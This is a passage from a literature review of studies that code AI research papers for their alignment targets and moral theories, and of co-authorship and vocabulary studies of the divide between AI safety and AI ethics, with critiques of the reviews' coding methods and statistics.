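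They acknowledge many of the study's limits. They don't claim to have covered the whole field, and describe their aim as forming "an initial hypothesis". They say that 94 papers is an acceptable number for close reading in the social sciences, which is true, although close reading doesn't make a sample representative. They also admit that the questions are hard to reduce to two or three answers. They considered a scale with more points but rejected it because they doubted that annotators would use it consistently.

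### Whether Schwartz is a monist

Smart and colleagues call Schwartz's theory "ultimately monistic" because, they reason, people resolve conflicts between his values through a hierarchy of importance. Other reviewers use the same theory as a list of competing values. Shen and colleagues, for example, sorted the values they found into his ten types and looked for gaps.

Schwartz (2022) writes that each person's values form an ordered system of priorities, and that trade-offs among competing values guide what people do. He adds that people can pursue conflicting values through different acts, at different times and in different settings, but not in a single act. For example, someone might take risks on holiday and play safe at work. Schwartz does not present the ten values as means to a more important eleventh value.

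*On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) treats this conflict as the most interesting part of Schwartz's theory. It criticizes most AI research for treating values as abstract entities with a preference ordering and paying little attention to how they interact. In its formal version of the theory, some pairs of values always conflict, and it calls these pairs "inherently conflicting".

The monist reading depends on the assumption, which many pluralists reject, that anyone who can rank values must be measuring them all by one underlying value. The philosopher James Griffin argued that there can be a "super-scale" without a "super-value", meaning that people can judge one thing to be worth more than another without finding an ingredient that both contain. Michael Stocker gives the example of choosing between lying on a beach and discussing philosophy. Someone might decide by asking which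 would make for a better day, without supposing that the two activities offer different amounts of the same good.

Smart and colleagues could reply that the scale is really a super-value, and point to their definition, which lets a monist order value in "a hierarchy of ends". The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly suggests that Griffin's own scale, "worth to one's life", may be a sophisticated form of monism. But the reply would classify as monists nearly all pluralists who think people can choose rationally between different values, so the rubric's contrast would distinguish little.

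Schwartz's theory may be neither monist nor pluralist, because those are views about what is ultimately valuable, while Schwartz describes what people find important. Monists and pluralists could both accept all his survey results and explain them differently. For example, a utilitarian who thinks that only happiness matters could say that people care about security and tradition because these tend to make them happy.

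The choice of label would change a review's counts. A program that weighs Schwartz's ten values against each other could be labelled pluralist, because it keeps the values separate, or monist, because it ends with one ranking. If Smart and colleagues applied their reading to every paper that uses Schwartz's theory, they would count even research about conflicts between values as evidence that computer scientists believe in only one value.

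## Reviews of values, norms and moral theory in machine ethics and language research

Some reviews start from moral concepts rather than alignment. They collect computing papers on programs that reason with values, moral language, or machine ethics, which is research on building moral theories or moral reasoning into machines. Norms and principles are more prominent in this work than in research on human feedback. Few of the papers address what AI systems in general should align to, but many put a moral standard into a program or dataset, and the reviews record which one.

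### Fifty-seven papers on reasoning with values

*A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* covers value-based reasoning, in which programs choose actions according to the values those actions promote. Morgan and Wyner searched three databases for "value-based reasoning" or "value-based argumentation" together with terms for AI, and kept 37 of 361 results. They then hand-picked 20 of the 38 papers from two 2023 workshops, one of which was called Value Engineering in AI. These workshop papers make up over a third of the sample, which may explain why "human value" and "value alignment" are among the newest common terms in the abstracts.

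For each paper, the reviewers filled in a form with nine questions, including how the paper defines "value", "goal" and "norm", whether it ranks values, how it connects values to goals, and what its limitations are.

Morgan and Wyner found that authors often use "value" without defining it. Some take the meaning for granted, and others describe an abstract framework and leave its users to fill in the values later. In such papers, "value" is a placeholder for preferences that readers are supposed to understand as moral. Authors who do define the term generally agree that values are "abstract principles that guide behaviour". A coder who accepted this definition could not code values and principles separately.

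The review doesn't report how many papers lack a definition, although the form would have made that count possible. It also can't show whether values are a more popular basis for reasoning than preferences, because the reviewers excluded a body of work on preference-based argumentation that doesn't explicitly consider values.

McKinlay and colleagues found that most of their papers rely on Schwartz's theory. Morgan and Wyner's review gives little support to the explanation that seemed likely, which is that McKinlay and colleagues had searched for value-based reasoning. Morgan and Wyner reviewed only that kind of research, and they cite five papers for definitions like Schwartz's and eight that treat values as abstract standards for comparing situations, though these may be examples rather than full counts.

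Morgan and Wyner concede that the relation between values and preferences remains unclear. Their example is someone who prefers apples to oranges because of the taste. They call having apples a "shallow" value and taste a more important one. Having an apple is hardly an abstract principle, so they use the word "value" inconsistently even while reviewing its definitions.

### How a program ranks actions by values

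Suppose the smoker's shopping assistant uses value-based reasoning. Its designers choose three values and mark whether each action promotes a value (+), demotes it (−) or leaves it unchanged (0).

| Action | Freedom | Health | Pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the carton | + | − | + |
| Remind her that she wants to quit, then order if she confirms | + | 0 | 0 |
| Order nicotine patches instead | − | + | − |

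No action is best on every value, so the assistant has to rank them. If freedom comes first and health second, it chooses the reminder, which ties with the carton on freedom and is better for health. If health comes first, it orders patches. If pleasure comes first, it orders the carton without comment.

Some systems use weights instead of a strict order. Suppose health has a weight of 0.5, freedom 0.3 and pleasure 0.2, and each plus counts as 1 and each minus as −1. The reminder then scores 0.3, while the carton and the patches both score 0. Health still matters most, but the assistant no longer orders patches, because they would reduce both the smoker's freedom and pleasure. So two research teams could name the same values in the same order and still build assistants that behave differently.

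Norms can limit the options before a system ranks them. For example, a norm against selling tobacco to children would rule out the sale if the customer were twelve. According to Morgan and Wyner, researchers mostly agree that norms mirror social conventions or legal concepts, and they write norms in a logic of what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. A system may also need a way to break a norm, since its designers can't foresee every situation.

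An assistant trained on rated outputs has no such table. If its raters favoured reminders, it would learn to give them, but the ratings wouldn't show whether the raters cared about the smoker's health or just found the reminder polite. With value-based reasoning, a critic can dispute a particular entry, for instance by arguing that an unwanted reminder reduces the smoker's freedom. But someone has to fill in the entries, and the program ignores any value that nobody listed. Morgan and Wyner found that the most common limitation of these systems is how complex they are to run in a real environment.

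Four of the reviewed papers have no explicit values in the program. One models how a school system allocates places, with the aim of improving equality. Its program contains rules about grades and disabilities, but nothing that represents equality. A coder would record the target as a value or as a set of rules depending on whether they read only the introduction or only the program.

The question of whose values to use also comes up in this research. Sixteen of the 57 papers discuss dialogue between parties, often using computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon's method, which gives each audience its own ranking of values. Two audiences can therefore disagree without either making a logical mistake. For example, the smoker and her doctor might accept every entry in the table but choose different rows because they rank the values differently.

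### Moral terms in language research

Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, reviewed 92 papers on morality in natural language processing. They searched three sites for terms such as "moral value", "deontology" and "virtues", and looked at the first 100 results from each. Removing duplicates and irrelevant papers left 84, and they added eight from reference lists.

The review's search terms did not include "alignment" or "preference", and only four of the 92 papers it covers are about aligning models with moral values. The largest group, 24 papers, is about predicting which moral values a text expresses. The review therefore shows how language researchers use moral terms, but provides little evidence of what they want AI systems to align to.

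Vida and colleagues coded each paper's goal, theoretical foundation, use of philosophical terms and data. For the foundation, they distinguished moral philosophy, the study of what people ought to do, from moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements.

| Foundation that the paper mentions | Papers |
|---|---|
| Moral psychology only | 49 |
| Moral philosophy only | 16 |
| Both | 10 |
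| Neither | 17 |

Fifty-nine papers mention moral psychology and 26 mention moral philosophy. Elsewhere, the review says that six papers mention both, but the totals add up to 92 only if ten do.

Most of the papers that draw on psychology base their approach on moral foundations theory (49 papers), while six use Schwartz's theory. Of the 26 papers that draw on philosophy, only 16 discuss an ethical theory in any detail. One paper calls moral foundations theory an ethical framework. Vida and colleagues correct this, noting that the theory explains why people judge things right or wrong but doesn't establish which judgements to accept.

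Sixty-one of the 92 papers (66%) do not define the terms they adopt. Vida and colleagues conclude that authors "rarely" provide definitions, which is too strong, since a third of the papers do. Smart and colleagues found a higher share without definitions (79%), but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Vida and colleagues looked for definitions of moral terms in papers about morality, whose authors had more reason to provide them.

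Where papers do define their terms, the definitions make the codes overlap. One paper defines moral values as commonsense norms, another as principles of right and wrong for an individual, and several others as the abstract motivations behind opinions and actions. A keyword count would record all of these as values, while a coder who followed the definitions would record norms, principles and something close to a psychological drive.

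Vida and colleagues also found a mismatch between what some authors say they are doing and what their models do. They name eleven papers that use data about people's moral views but produce models that judge new situations. A well-known example is Delphi, which predicts people's moral judgements. Vida and colleagues object that what people believe is right does not establish what is right. If most users of a forum call the smoker selfish for smoking on her balcony, a model trained on their posts can predict that verdict, but the verdict isn't correct just because most users agree with it.

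Vida and colleagues recommend that researchers name an ethical theory and build it into their models. Naming a theory would help readers and coders, but it wouldn't settle which theory a developer should choose, and they acknowledge that no ethical framework is universally accepted. Users who reject the chosen theory would have no more reason to accept the model's verdicts than a forum's.

### Which moral theories machine ethics uses

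Reviews of machine ethics usually sort papers under consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, the three families of moral theory that McKinlay and colleagues also found most often. In the cigarette case, a consequentialist would compare the smoker's future with and without the carton. A deontologist might ask whether the assistant has a duty to respect her decision, and a virtue ethicist would ask what an honest and caring shopkeeper would do. All three approaches concern what the assistant morally ought to do, so a coder using Gabriel's list would put them under "values".

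In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 49 papers that implement an ethical machine or describe one in enough detail to build it. They searched eight databases and followed up related work. Two philosophers and a computer scientist judged which moral theory each system uses, and discussed their disagreements over several rounds. They could not agree on four papers, which they labelled "ambiguous" along with others that gave too little detail or drew on ideas from outside moral philosophy.

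The reviewers also sent their classifications to the people who had built the systems, a check that few coding studies include. Eighteen of the 45 authors replied. Six agreed with everything, and 12 proposed changes or extra citations, most of them minor. The reviewers changed six entries across four papers.

In a later review, *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) look at reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They searched seven databases for work published before January 2024 and got 605 results. Their search terms included "value alignment", which the earlier review's did not. They give the number of papers they kept as 62 in one place and 48 in another, and their list of moral theories covers 43.

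Counting the entries in the two reviews gives these totals:

| Moral basis | Machine ethics systems | Reinforcement learning papers |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 15 | 12 |
| Consequentialism | 9 | 11 |
| Virtue ethics | 0 | 4 |
| Particularism (case by case, without general rules) | 2 | no category |
| Several theories combined | 12 | no category |
| Left to the user to choose | 4 | no category |
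| Human expert values | no category | 13 |
| Ambiguous or unspecified | 8 | 5 |

One paper in the first column and two in the second appear under two headings.

Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that virtue ethics is rare because character is harder to turn into software than rules or outcomes. One of the 12 combined systems includes it. Interest in virtue has probably grown since then. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, list seven works based on virtue, six of them from 2019 or later. But their survey is not meant to be exhaustive, so we can't tell from it whether the share of work based on virtue has increased.

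"Human expert values" is the largest group in the second column and the closest to mainstream alignment research. Vishwanath and colleagues use it for papers that optimise a measure based on people's evaluations. It includes five of the seven papers they list under inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches someone perform a task and infers their goal. One of the five is about a robot chef that learns to cook what its owner likes. The reviewers count this paper under "values", although they remark that it seems to be more about preferences than ethics.

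### One system, two moral theories

The figures for deontology and consequentialism depend heavily on the coding rules. Vishwanath and colleagues found that most papers never state their ethical basis, so they had to infer it. If a system had rules or norms written into it, they coded the paper as deontological, even if the system then maximised a score. If the paper didn't explicitly mention such rules, they coded it as consequentialist, unless it fitted another group. Some of the 11 papers coded as consequentialist may therefore be by people who never considered the theory.

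The rule also puts closely related papers in different categories. Four papers by one team use the same game, in which agents must put rubbish in a bin and not throw it at each other. The review codes two as consequentialist and two as deontological. The papers may differ in ways that justify this, but someone who saw only the totals would assume the field was divided between two moral outlooks.

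Reviews can also classify the same work differently. Tolmeijer and colleagues call a 2018 robot system by Vanderelst and Winfield an uncontroversial case of consequentialism. Zhong and colleagues list work by Vanderelst and Winfield from the same year under rules, because it uses Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Both descriptions could be fair if a robot predicts the outcomes of its actions and then checks them against the laws. Tolmeijer and colleagues also classify a 2018 paper by Noothigattu and colleagues as deontological, but Zhong and colleagues group it with work that surveys the general public, which would make it research on preferences.

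Tolmeijer and colleagues explain why behaviour alone can't show which moral theory a machine follows in such cases. A machine might have a rule against selling cigarettes to children because selling them violates a duty, or because everyone is better off if machines keep the rule. The program could be identical under either theory.

"Deontology" is also a much broader label than it sounds. In the survey by Zhong and colleagues, it covers systems built on Kant's categorical imperative, but also a car that follows the Highway Code, a drone that follows the Rules of the Air and robots that learn social norms. Most of these systems would count as following norms in the sense used by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want each system to meet the standards of its role. The survey therefore classes a good deal of work on norms under a moral theory that its researchers may not hold.

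"Principle" has a similar problem. In *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) point out that writers on AI use the word both for rules derived from moral theories, such as "maximise total welfare", and for themes such as transparency, privacy and accountability. Their review of 60 works covers only the first kind. It lists 22 works under utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, and two under "do no harm". They searched for "utilitarianism" by name but not for "harm", which may have increased the difference. They also found many papers that refer to deontology or consequentialism without saying which version they mean. This makes the theory hard to implement, because a system designed to maximise welfare needs a definition of welfare.

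### Western theories and the missing categories

*Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI's social effects, describes virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism as the three pillars of Western moral philosophy. It contrasts them with other traditions, including Confucian, Shinto and Hindu thought, and with religious frameworks such as Islam. The machine ethics reviews use the three Western approaches as their main categories and have no category for any other tradition.

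This kind of codebook can't measure how much Western theories dominate. Coders might classify a care robot designed around Confucian duties to one's parents as deontological because of the duties, as virtue ethics because of the character those duties are supposed to develop, or as ambiguous. In each case, the totals wouldn't show that the idea was Confucian.

The lists of individual theories are better evidence that Western theories dominate the field. Zhong and colleagues name the source behind each rule-based or consequence-based system they discuss, including Kant's ethics, just war theory and several forms of utilitarianism. None of the moral theories they name comes from a non-Western tradition, though a survey of representative papers could have missed exceptions.

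The language research is also narrow in the languages and data sources it uses. In the review by Vida and colleagues, about three quarters of the 33 papers that specify a language deal with English. Of all 92 papers reviewed, 32 use data from Twitter and nine use Reddit. A model trained on this material learns moral views from the people who post there, even if its developers never mention a Western philosopher. Vida and colleagues list their reliance on Western philosophy as a limitation of their review.

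### How machine ethics and alignment state their goals

Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025) compare the two fields in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*. They describe machine ethics as giving machines the ability to make ethical decisions, so that they behave well towards people and other machines. Machine ethics researchers typically take a moral theory and try to build it into an agent. Alignment researchers try to make AI behave as people intend or to align it with human values. Because people disagree about moral theories, alignment researchers look for values that people share.

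In the smoker's case, a machine ethicist might design the assistant to respect her autonomy because Kant's ethics requires it. This could impose a theory she rejects. An alignment researcher might instead ask her, or many people, what the assistant should do. The result would depend on whom the researcher asks, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik warn that leaving out some groups could lead to harmful decisions about them.

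The comparison is useful, but it gives alignment two different targets. In the abstract, alignment researchers want AI to behave "as intended by humans", while in a table summarising the two fields, the goal is alignment with "(shared) human values". Intentions and values, which the definition by Ji and colleagues also combines, are separate items on Gabriel's list and can conflict.

Vishwanath and Slavkovik also present RLHF as a way to collect an "overlapping consensus". The political philosopher John Rawls used the phrase for cases where people with different moral outlooks support the same principles, each for their own reasons. Contractors who choose between two chatbot answers don't have to agree on any principle, or even on which answer is better, and those who trained InstructGPT often disagreed. Counting RLHF as a search for shared principles would make the alignment literature look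 more concerned with political philosophy than its methods suggest.

A score can reward obedience to a strict rule, so Vishwanath and Slavkovik go too far when they suggest that current AI is "utilitarian, by design" because training maximises a score. The argument by Smart and colleagues about preference optimisation goes too far for the same reason. Vishwanath and Slavkovik recognised this in their earlier review with Dennis, which coded systems that learn norms through rewards as deontological. In the 2025 paper, the two partly concede the point by adding that developers can build norms and constraints into such systems.

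This position paper relies on selected examples, so it can't show how many researchers in either field hold the goals it describes. The two fields are also hard to separate. Delphi's creators describe it as drawing on Rawls, which sounds like machine ethics, but they trained it to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States, which is closer to alignment with human opinion. A coder assigning Delphi to one field would have to decide whether the stated theory or the training data matters more.

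### No coded sample of philosophy journals

No study appears to have systematically coded philosophy journal articles for their authors' views on what AI should be aligned to. The closest work is an informal forum post, *Reading the ethicists*, whose author set out to read the October 2020 special issue on AI of *Science and Engineering Ethics* and skim the journal's later articles on AI. The post has no codebook, and its author calls it "stream of consciousness reactions". The journal also covers research ethics and engineering as well as philosophy.

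In the reviews, "philosophy" mostly means philosophical concepts in computing papers. In the review by Vida and colleagues, the 26 papers that mention moral philosophy are about language technology. Tolmeijer and colleagues had philosophers among their coders, but they coded only papers that described a system someone could build, which ruled out purely theoretical work. Woodgate and Ajmeri include philosophical texts in their tables, among them Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863) and works by Kant and Rawls. These texts explain the theories that computer scientists borrow, but they don't discuss AI.

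A robotics paper that cites Kant is evidence of how engineers use Kant, but it doesn't show whether philosophers who write about AI want systems to follow duties, produce good outcomes or, as Gabriel proposes, keep to principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept. To find out, a review would have to sample papers from journals such as *Philosophy & Technology* and *Minds and Machines*. A keyword search for "alignment" would miss much of this work, because philosophers were discussing artificial morality and moral agency in machines before that word became common.

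## Co-authorship and vocabulary studies of the divide between research communities

Other researchers have studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics without coding what papers say AI systems should be aligned to. They count who writes papers with whom, or measure how papers from one community treat the other's work. AI safety aims to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliable and under human control. AI ethics studies bias, discrimination, surveillance and other social harms. Both communities write about alignment, and if they mean different things by it, a coding study's results will depend on which community its papers come from.

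### Sorting 6,442 papers by keyword

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from twelve conferences: four on AI and machine learning, five on language research and three on ethics or safety. They listed 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". They kept papers that matched at least one keyword, then had a language model discard any whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers. The published version, Roytburg and Miller (2026), reports the same headline figures.

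Keywords also determined which community a paper belonged to:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{safety matches}}{\text{safety matches} + \text{ethics matches}}$$

Papers that score 1 count as pure safety, those that score 0 count as pure ethics, and those in between count as mixed. Authors get labels the same way, from the scores of all their papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
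| Papers | 2,874 (45%) | 2,959 (46%) | 609 (9%) |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) |

Few papers use both vocabularies, but just over half of the authors with more than one paper use both, so the communities look less separate than the study's title suggests.

The keywords give little information about alignment targets. "Human feedback" is on the safety list and "machine ethics" is on the ethics list. A paper on training the smoker's shopping assistant with people's ratings would therefore count as safety, and a paper on programming it with Kant's ethics would count as ethics, even if the goal in both were for it to respect her decisions. Neither published list includes "preferences", "intentions" or "norms".

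Two annotators checked 120 of the language model's decisions about whether a paper belonged in the study. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113. They did not check whether papers were correctly classified as safety or ethics. For example, an ethics paper about hate speech would be classified as mixed if it mentioned "out-of-distribution" data, because that term is a safety keyword.

### Counting collaborations

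The researchers then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% joined authors from the same community. Their figures imply that of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the communities. If the same authors had chosen collaborators at random, about half of the links would have joined authors from the same community.

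Roytburg and Miller describe the 83% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but their labels rule this out. A paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could not contain ethics keywords, which would make the safety author mixed, or safety keywords, which would make the ethics author mixed. Every paper in the set contains at least one keyword, so the set cannot include such a paper. Among truly pure authors, 100% of links would therefore stay within a community. The links that cross between communities must involve mixed authors, whom Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned to whichever side they lean towards.

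The same problem inflates the 83%. Co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper helps determine both of their labels, so the labels will often match even if neither author cares which community a colleague belongs to. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among the authors. The test rules out chance, but shuffling also breaks the connection between a paper and its authors' labels, so it can't show how much of the 83% comes from the method. Labelling each pair of authors only by papers they did not write together would avoid the problem.

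The study also measures the distance between two people in the network, which is the length of the shortest route between them. Each link's length is one divided by the number of papers the two people it connects wrote together, so one joint paper gives a length of 1 and four give 0.25. If a safety researcher has written two papers with a colleague who has written four with an ethics researcher, the distance between the two researchers is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. This route has two links, or "hops".

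Average distances within and between the communities were similar, though routes between them tended to be somewhat longer. The hop counts show a much weaker divide than the 83% suggests:

| Share of pairs with a route of at most... | 3 hops | 5 hops | 7 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics authors | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

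In the co-authorship network, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are within five hops of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled. But these mixed pairs are still more likely to be within five hops than pairs of two ethics authors. The figures fit a closely connected safety community and a loosely connected ethics community at least as well as they fit two closed communities.

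Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the communities depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors account for 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. But the figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of the concentration arises because a few people have very many co-authors, not because of the divide.

### Four ways to treat the other field

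Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what AI ethics and AI safety papers say about each other's field rather than who wrote them. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They took the ethics papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT. For the safety papers, they extended an earlier collection with work by individual researchers and from 35 labs and other sources.

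A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the relationship between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it never does this and 4 if this is its central topic. Integration measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper scores 1 if it stays within one field or treats the other only as an opponent, and 4 if it builds a joint definition, method or proposal. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, so combining the two scores sorts the papers into four groups. The researchers left out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

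| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Low engagement | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |
| High engagement | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |

One coexistence paper asks members of the public how a language model should behave, but barely discusses safety researchers' main worries. A confrontational paper argues that fears of losing control over AI assume systems that work much better than real ones. In a bridging paper, Varshney argues that a model's values should come from the communities that will use it.

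A paper can share the other field's methods and still count as disengaged. Under the model's instructions, an ethics paper about RLHF gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses the positions of safety researchers. The 95.4% also includes papers with little reason to discuss the other field. For example, the study cites a paper on learning rates, a technical setting in training, as safety research. Low engagement is unsurprising if many papers are that narrow.

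A quarter of the ethics papers and two fifths of the safety papers mention the other field, mostly in passing. Only 32 papers are openly confrontational, and 26 of them are ethics papers.

### How well the model's scores held up

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three small groups and 100 random papers from the disengaged group. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their score differed from the model's, they read its explanation and changed their own score if it convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, and left 163 papers in the small groups.

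The lower figures better indicate whether a person reading alone would give the same score as the model. The higher ones measure agreement after the people had read the model's arguments, so they are not an independent check. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between their two annotators, but this is the share of decisions on which the two agreed (111 out of 120), with no correction for chance.

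The main result would hold despite many classification errors. Even if all 100 of the disengaged papers checked had passed, up to about 3% of the rest, or around 100 papers, could be in the wrong group at the usual 95% confidence level. Moving them would still leave more than 90% of the papers disengaged, but it would increase the combined size of the three small groups by more than half. The difference between 59 bridging papers and 72 coexistence papers is therefore too small to mean much.

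### A shared word with different meanings

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the fields' vocabularies. Words about injustice, racial disparity and people's lack of recourse against automated decisions appear almost only in the ethics papers, and words about catastrophic risks, backdoor attacks and out-of-distribution errors almost only in the safety papers. Over time the texts have become more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. The researchers caution that AI writing tools may be part of the reason, since such tools make everyone's prose more alike.

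Shared words can also have unrelated meanings, and the study gives two examples for "alignment". In one paper, the word refers to whether different pieces of text adjust the model in the same direction during training. In the other, it refers to how closely a model's decision-making resembles a person's. A keyword search would find both papers, but the first has no alignment target, and the second measures a resemblance that may or may not be desirable.

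Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh present these as examples of vocabulary that both fields share. But neither paper appeared at AIES or FAccT, so both presumably belong to the safety collection. They therefore show that the word has several meanings within that collection, but not that safety and ethics researchers use it differently.

### What the divide shows about targets

Separate research communities can want to align systems to the same target. Suppose one researcher tests whether the smoker's assistant keeps ordering cigarettes after she cancels, and another tests whether it misunderstands customers who write in a regional dialect. They would use different keywords, publish in different places and perhaps never meet, yet both want the assistant to do what the customer means. Two co-authors could also disagree about the target. One might value ratings as a record of what people prefer, and the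 other as evidence of how a good assistant behaves.

Roytburg and Miller write that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. This may fairly describe the two groups' priorities, but neither control nor justice is on Gabriel's list of targets, and each is compatible with several of them. The contrast is closer to Jha and colleagues' distinction between takeover avoidance and social judiciousness.

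Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety researchers both develop methods for learning what people want. Their ethics categories include "human preference / value elicitation", with 114 papers, and their safety categories include "reward modeling and inverse RL for human values", with 122. These counts are evidence of shared interests, but they can't show whether the fields agree on a target, because the first label combines preferences and values, and the second covers methods that often learn values from preferences.

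Papers that engage closely with the other field are more likely to discuss values. About 30% of the bridging and confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers, and the figures for reward learning are similar. Bridging papers tend to apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a model should follow. In confrontational papers, researchers question whether developers can combine disputed values into a single target. This disagreement about targets involves only a few dozen papers.

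### Safety and ethics are not machine learning and philosophy

In these studies, the divide between safety and ethics differs from the one between machine learning and philosophy, so a computer scientist who proves a theorem about fairness counts as an ethics researcher and a philosopher who writes about human extinction counts as a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller trace safety research back to philosophers, including Bostrom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety papers include an article from the journal *Philosophical Studies* on whether researchers can detect a language model's lies from its internal states. Their annotations also include 370 papers on how to measure fairness, a topic that involves at least as much statistics as moral theory.

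The two divisions do overlap in journals. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers up to 2019 and found technical safety research most often in computing journals such as *Expert Systems with Applications*. AI ethics appeared more in journals where philosophers publish, such as *Minds and Machines* and *Ethics and Information Technology*. Juric and colleagues also classified AI ethics as a branch of AI safety, so even the boundary between these two fields varies with the classification used.

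A comparison of disciplines would need to record each author's discipline. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a review of writing on whether AI systems matter morally, did this for lead authors and counted 82 works from philosophy or ethics and 30 from computing. It did not concern alignment targets, but reviewers of alignment papers could use the same method.

Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, inferred authors' disciplines on a much larger scale, using about 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. They assigned an author to a broad area, such as computer science and engineering, if at least 90% of that author's earlier publications fell into it. They then trained a classifier to find sentences about ethical or social concerns in the papers' abstracts, introductions and conclusions.

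Such sentences made up 20.9% of the text when a team included a social scientist or humanities scholar, and 7.8% when it consisted only of computer scientists. But computer scientists working without other disciplines wrote 49.0% of these sentences in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. A paper about ethics is therefore weak evidence that a philosopher helped write it. The study groups philosophers with social scientists, so it can't measure philosophers' contribution separately. It also counts both safety and fairness as social concerns, so it doesn't measure the divide between those two fields.

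A review of alignment targets that included philosophy journals could also record each author's discipline, but it should compare authors who write on the same topic. If philosophers and computer scientists who write about AI assistants named different targets, that would be evidence of a divide between disciplines. If targets differed only between safety papers and ethics papers, discipline would matter less.

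### Separate institutions or separate problems

Roytburg and Miller think the barriers between safety and ethics are more social and institutional than intellectual. They point to separate conferences, funding and university departments, but they measured neither funding nor departments. Their figures for conferences are evidence against such a separation. The three specialised conferences supplied only 1,461 of the 6,442 papers. Even if all of those were pure ethics papers, half of the pure ethics papers would still have come from general AI and language conferences, which also publish safety research.

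Funding may still matter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that it could be a main cause of confrontation between the fields, but leave the question to later research. They also ask whether some of the tension comes from differences in training. Roytburg and Miller outline such differences, writing that effective altruism, a movement that gives priority to preventing human extinction, has strongly influenced safety research, while ethics research draws on critical theory and the social study of science.

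They also describe two substantive disputes. Some ethics researchers object that worrying about extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Some engineers object that calls for justice are too vague to implement. These disputes give researchers intellectual reasons not to work together, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the barriers are mainly institutional.

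Another explanation is that the groups study different problems. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) describes ethics as mostly concerned with the gradual effects of present-day AI, and safety as more concerned with drastic effects of future AI. It attributes the apparent conflict over attention and resources mostly to misunderstanding. If this account is right, a lack of joint papers may be ordinary division of labour, like that between heart surgeons and dermatologists.

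The papers' content gives this explanation some support. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers deals with making models robust to attacks, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do. A researcher can work on such attacks without having a view on algorithmic discrimination, whatever conferences they attend.

Safety research also has its own divisions. *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science PhD students, maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They found that the leading AI companies are surprisingly insular, and they compare the field to a "trading zone" where different institutions meet. If safety researchers stay within their own institutions even when they work on related problems, Roytburg and Miller's 83% is hard to interpret without a comparison. They compare it with random networks, but not with other neighbouring fields, such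 as speech recognition and machine translation.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by looking at a problem that both communities study, such as how to find out what people want from an AI system. If the people working on that problem still co-authored papers only within their own community, a difference in research problems could not explain the divide.

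## How far coders agree and what the figures mean

Every percentage in a coding study depends on how someone labeled each paper. If a second reader would label many of them differently, the percentage reflects the first reader's judgment as much as the papers' content. Researchers test for this by measuring inter-coder agreement, or how often independent readers choose the same code. Several reviews of alignment papers report it, but they use different statistics and apply them to different decisions.

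### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the simplest measure:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{papers on which both coders chose the same code}}{\text{papers that both coders read}}$$

It takes no account of luck. Two people who write "no" on every form without reading anything agree 100% of the time. Cohen's kappa therefore subtracts the agreement that two coders would reach by chance if each handed out codes at random in their usual proportions:

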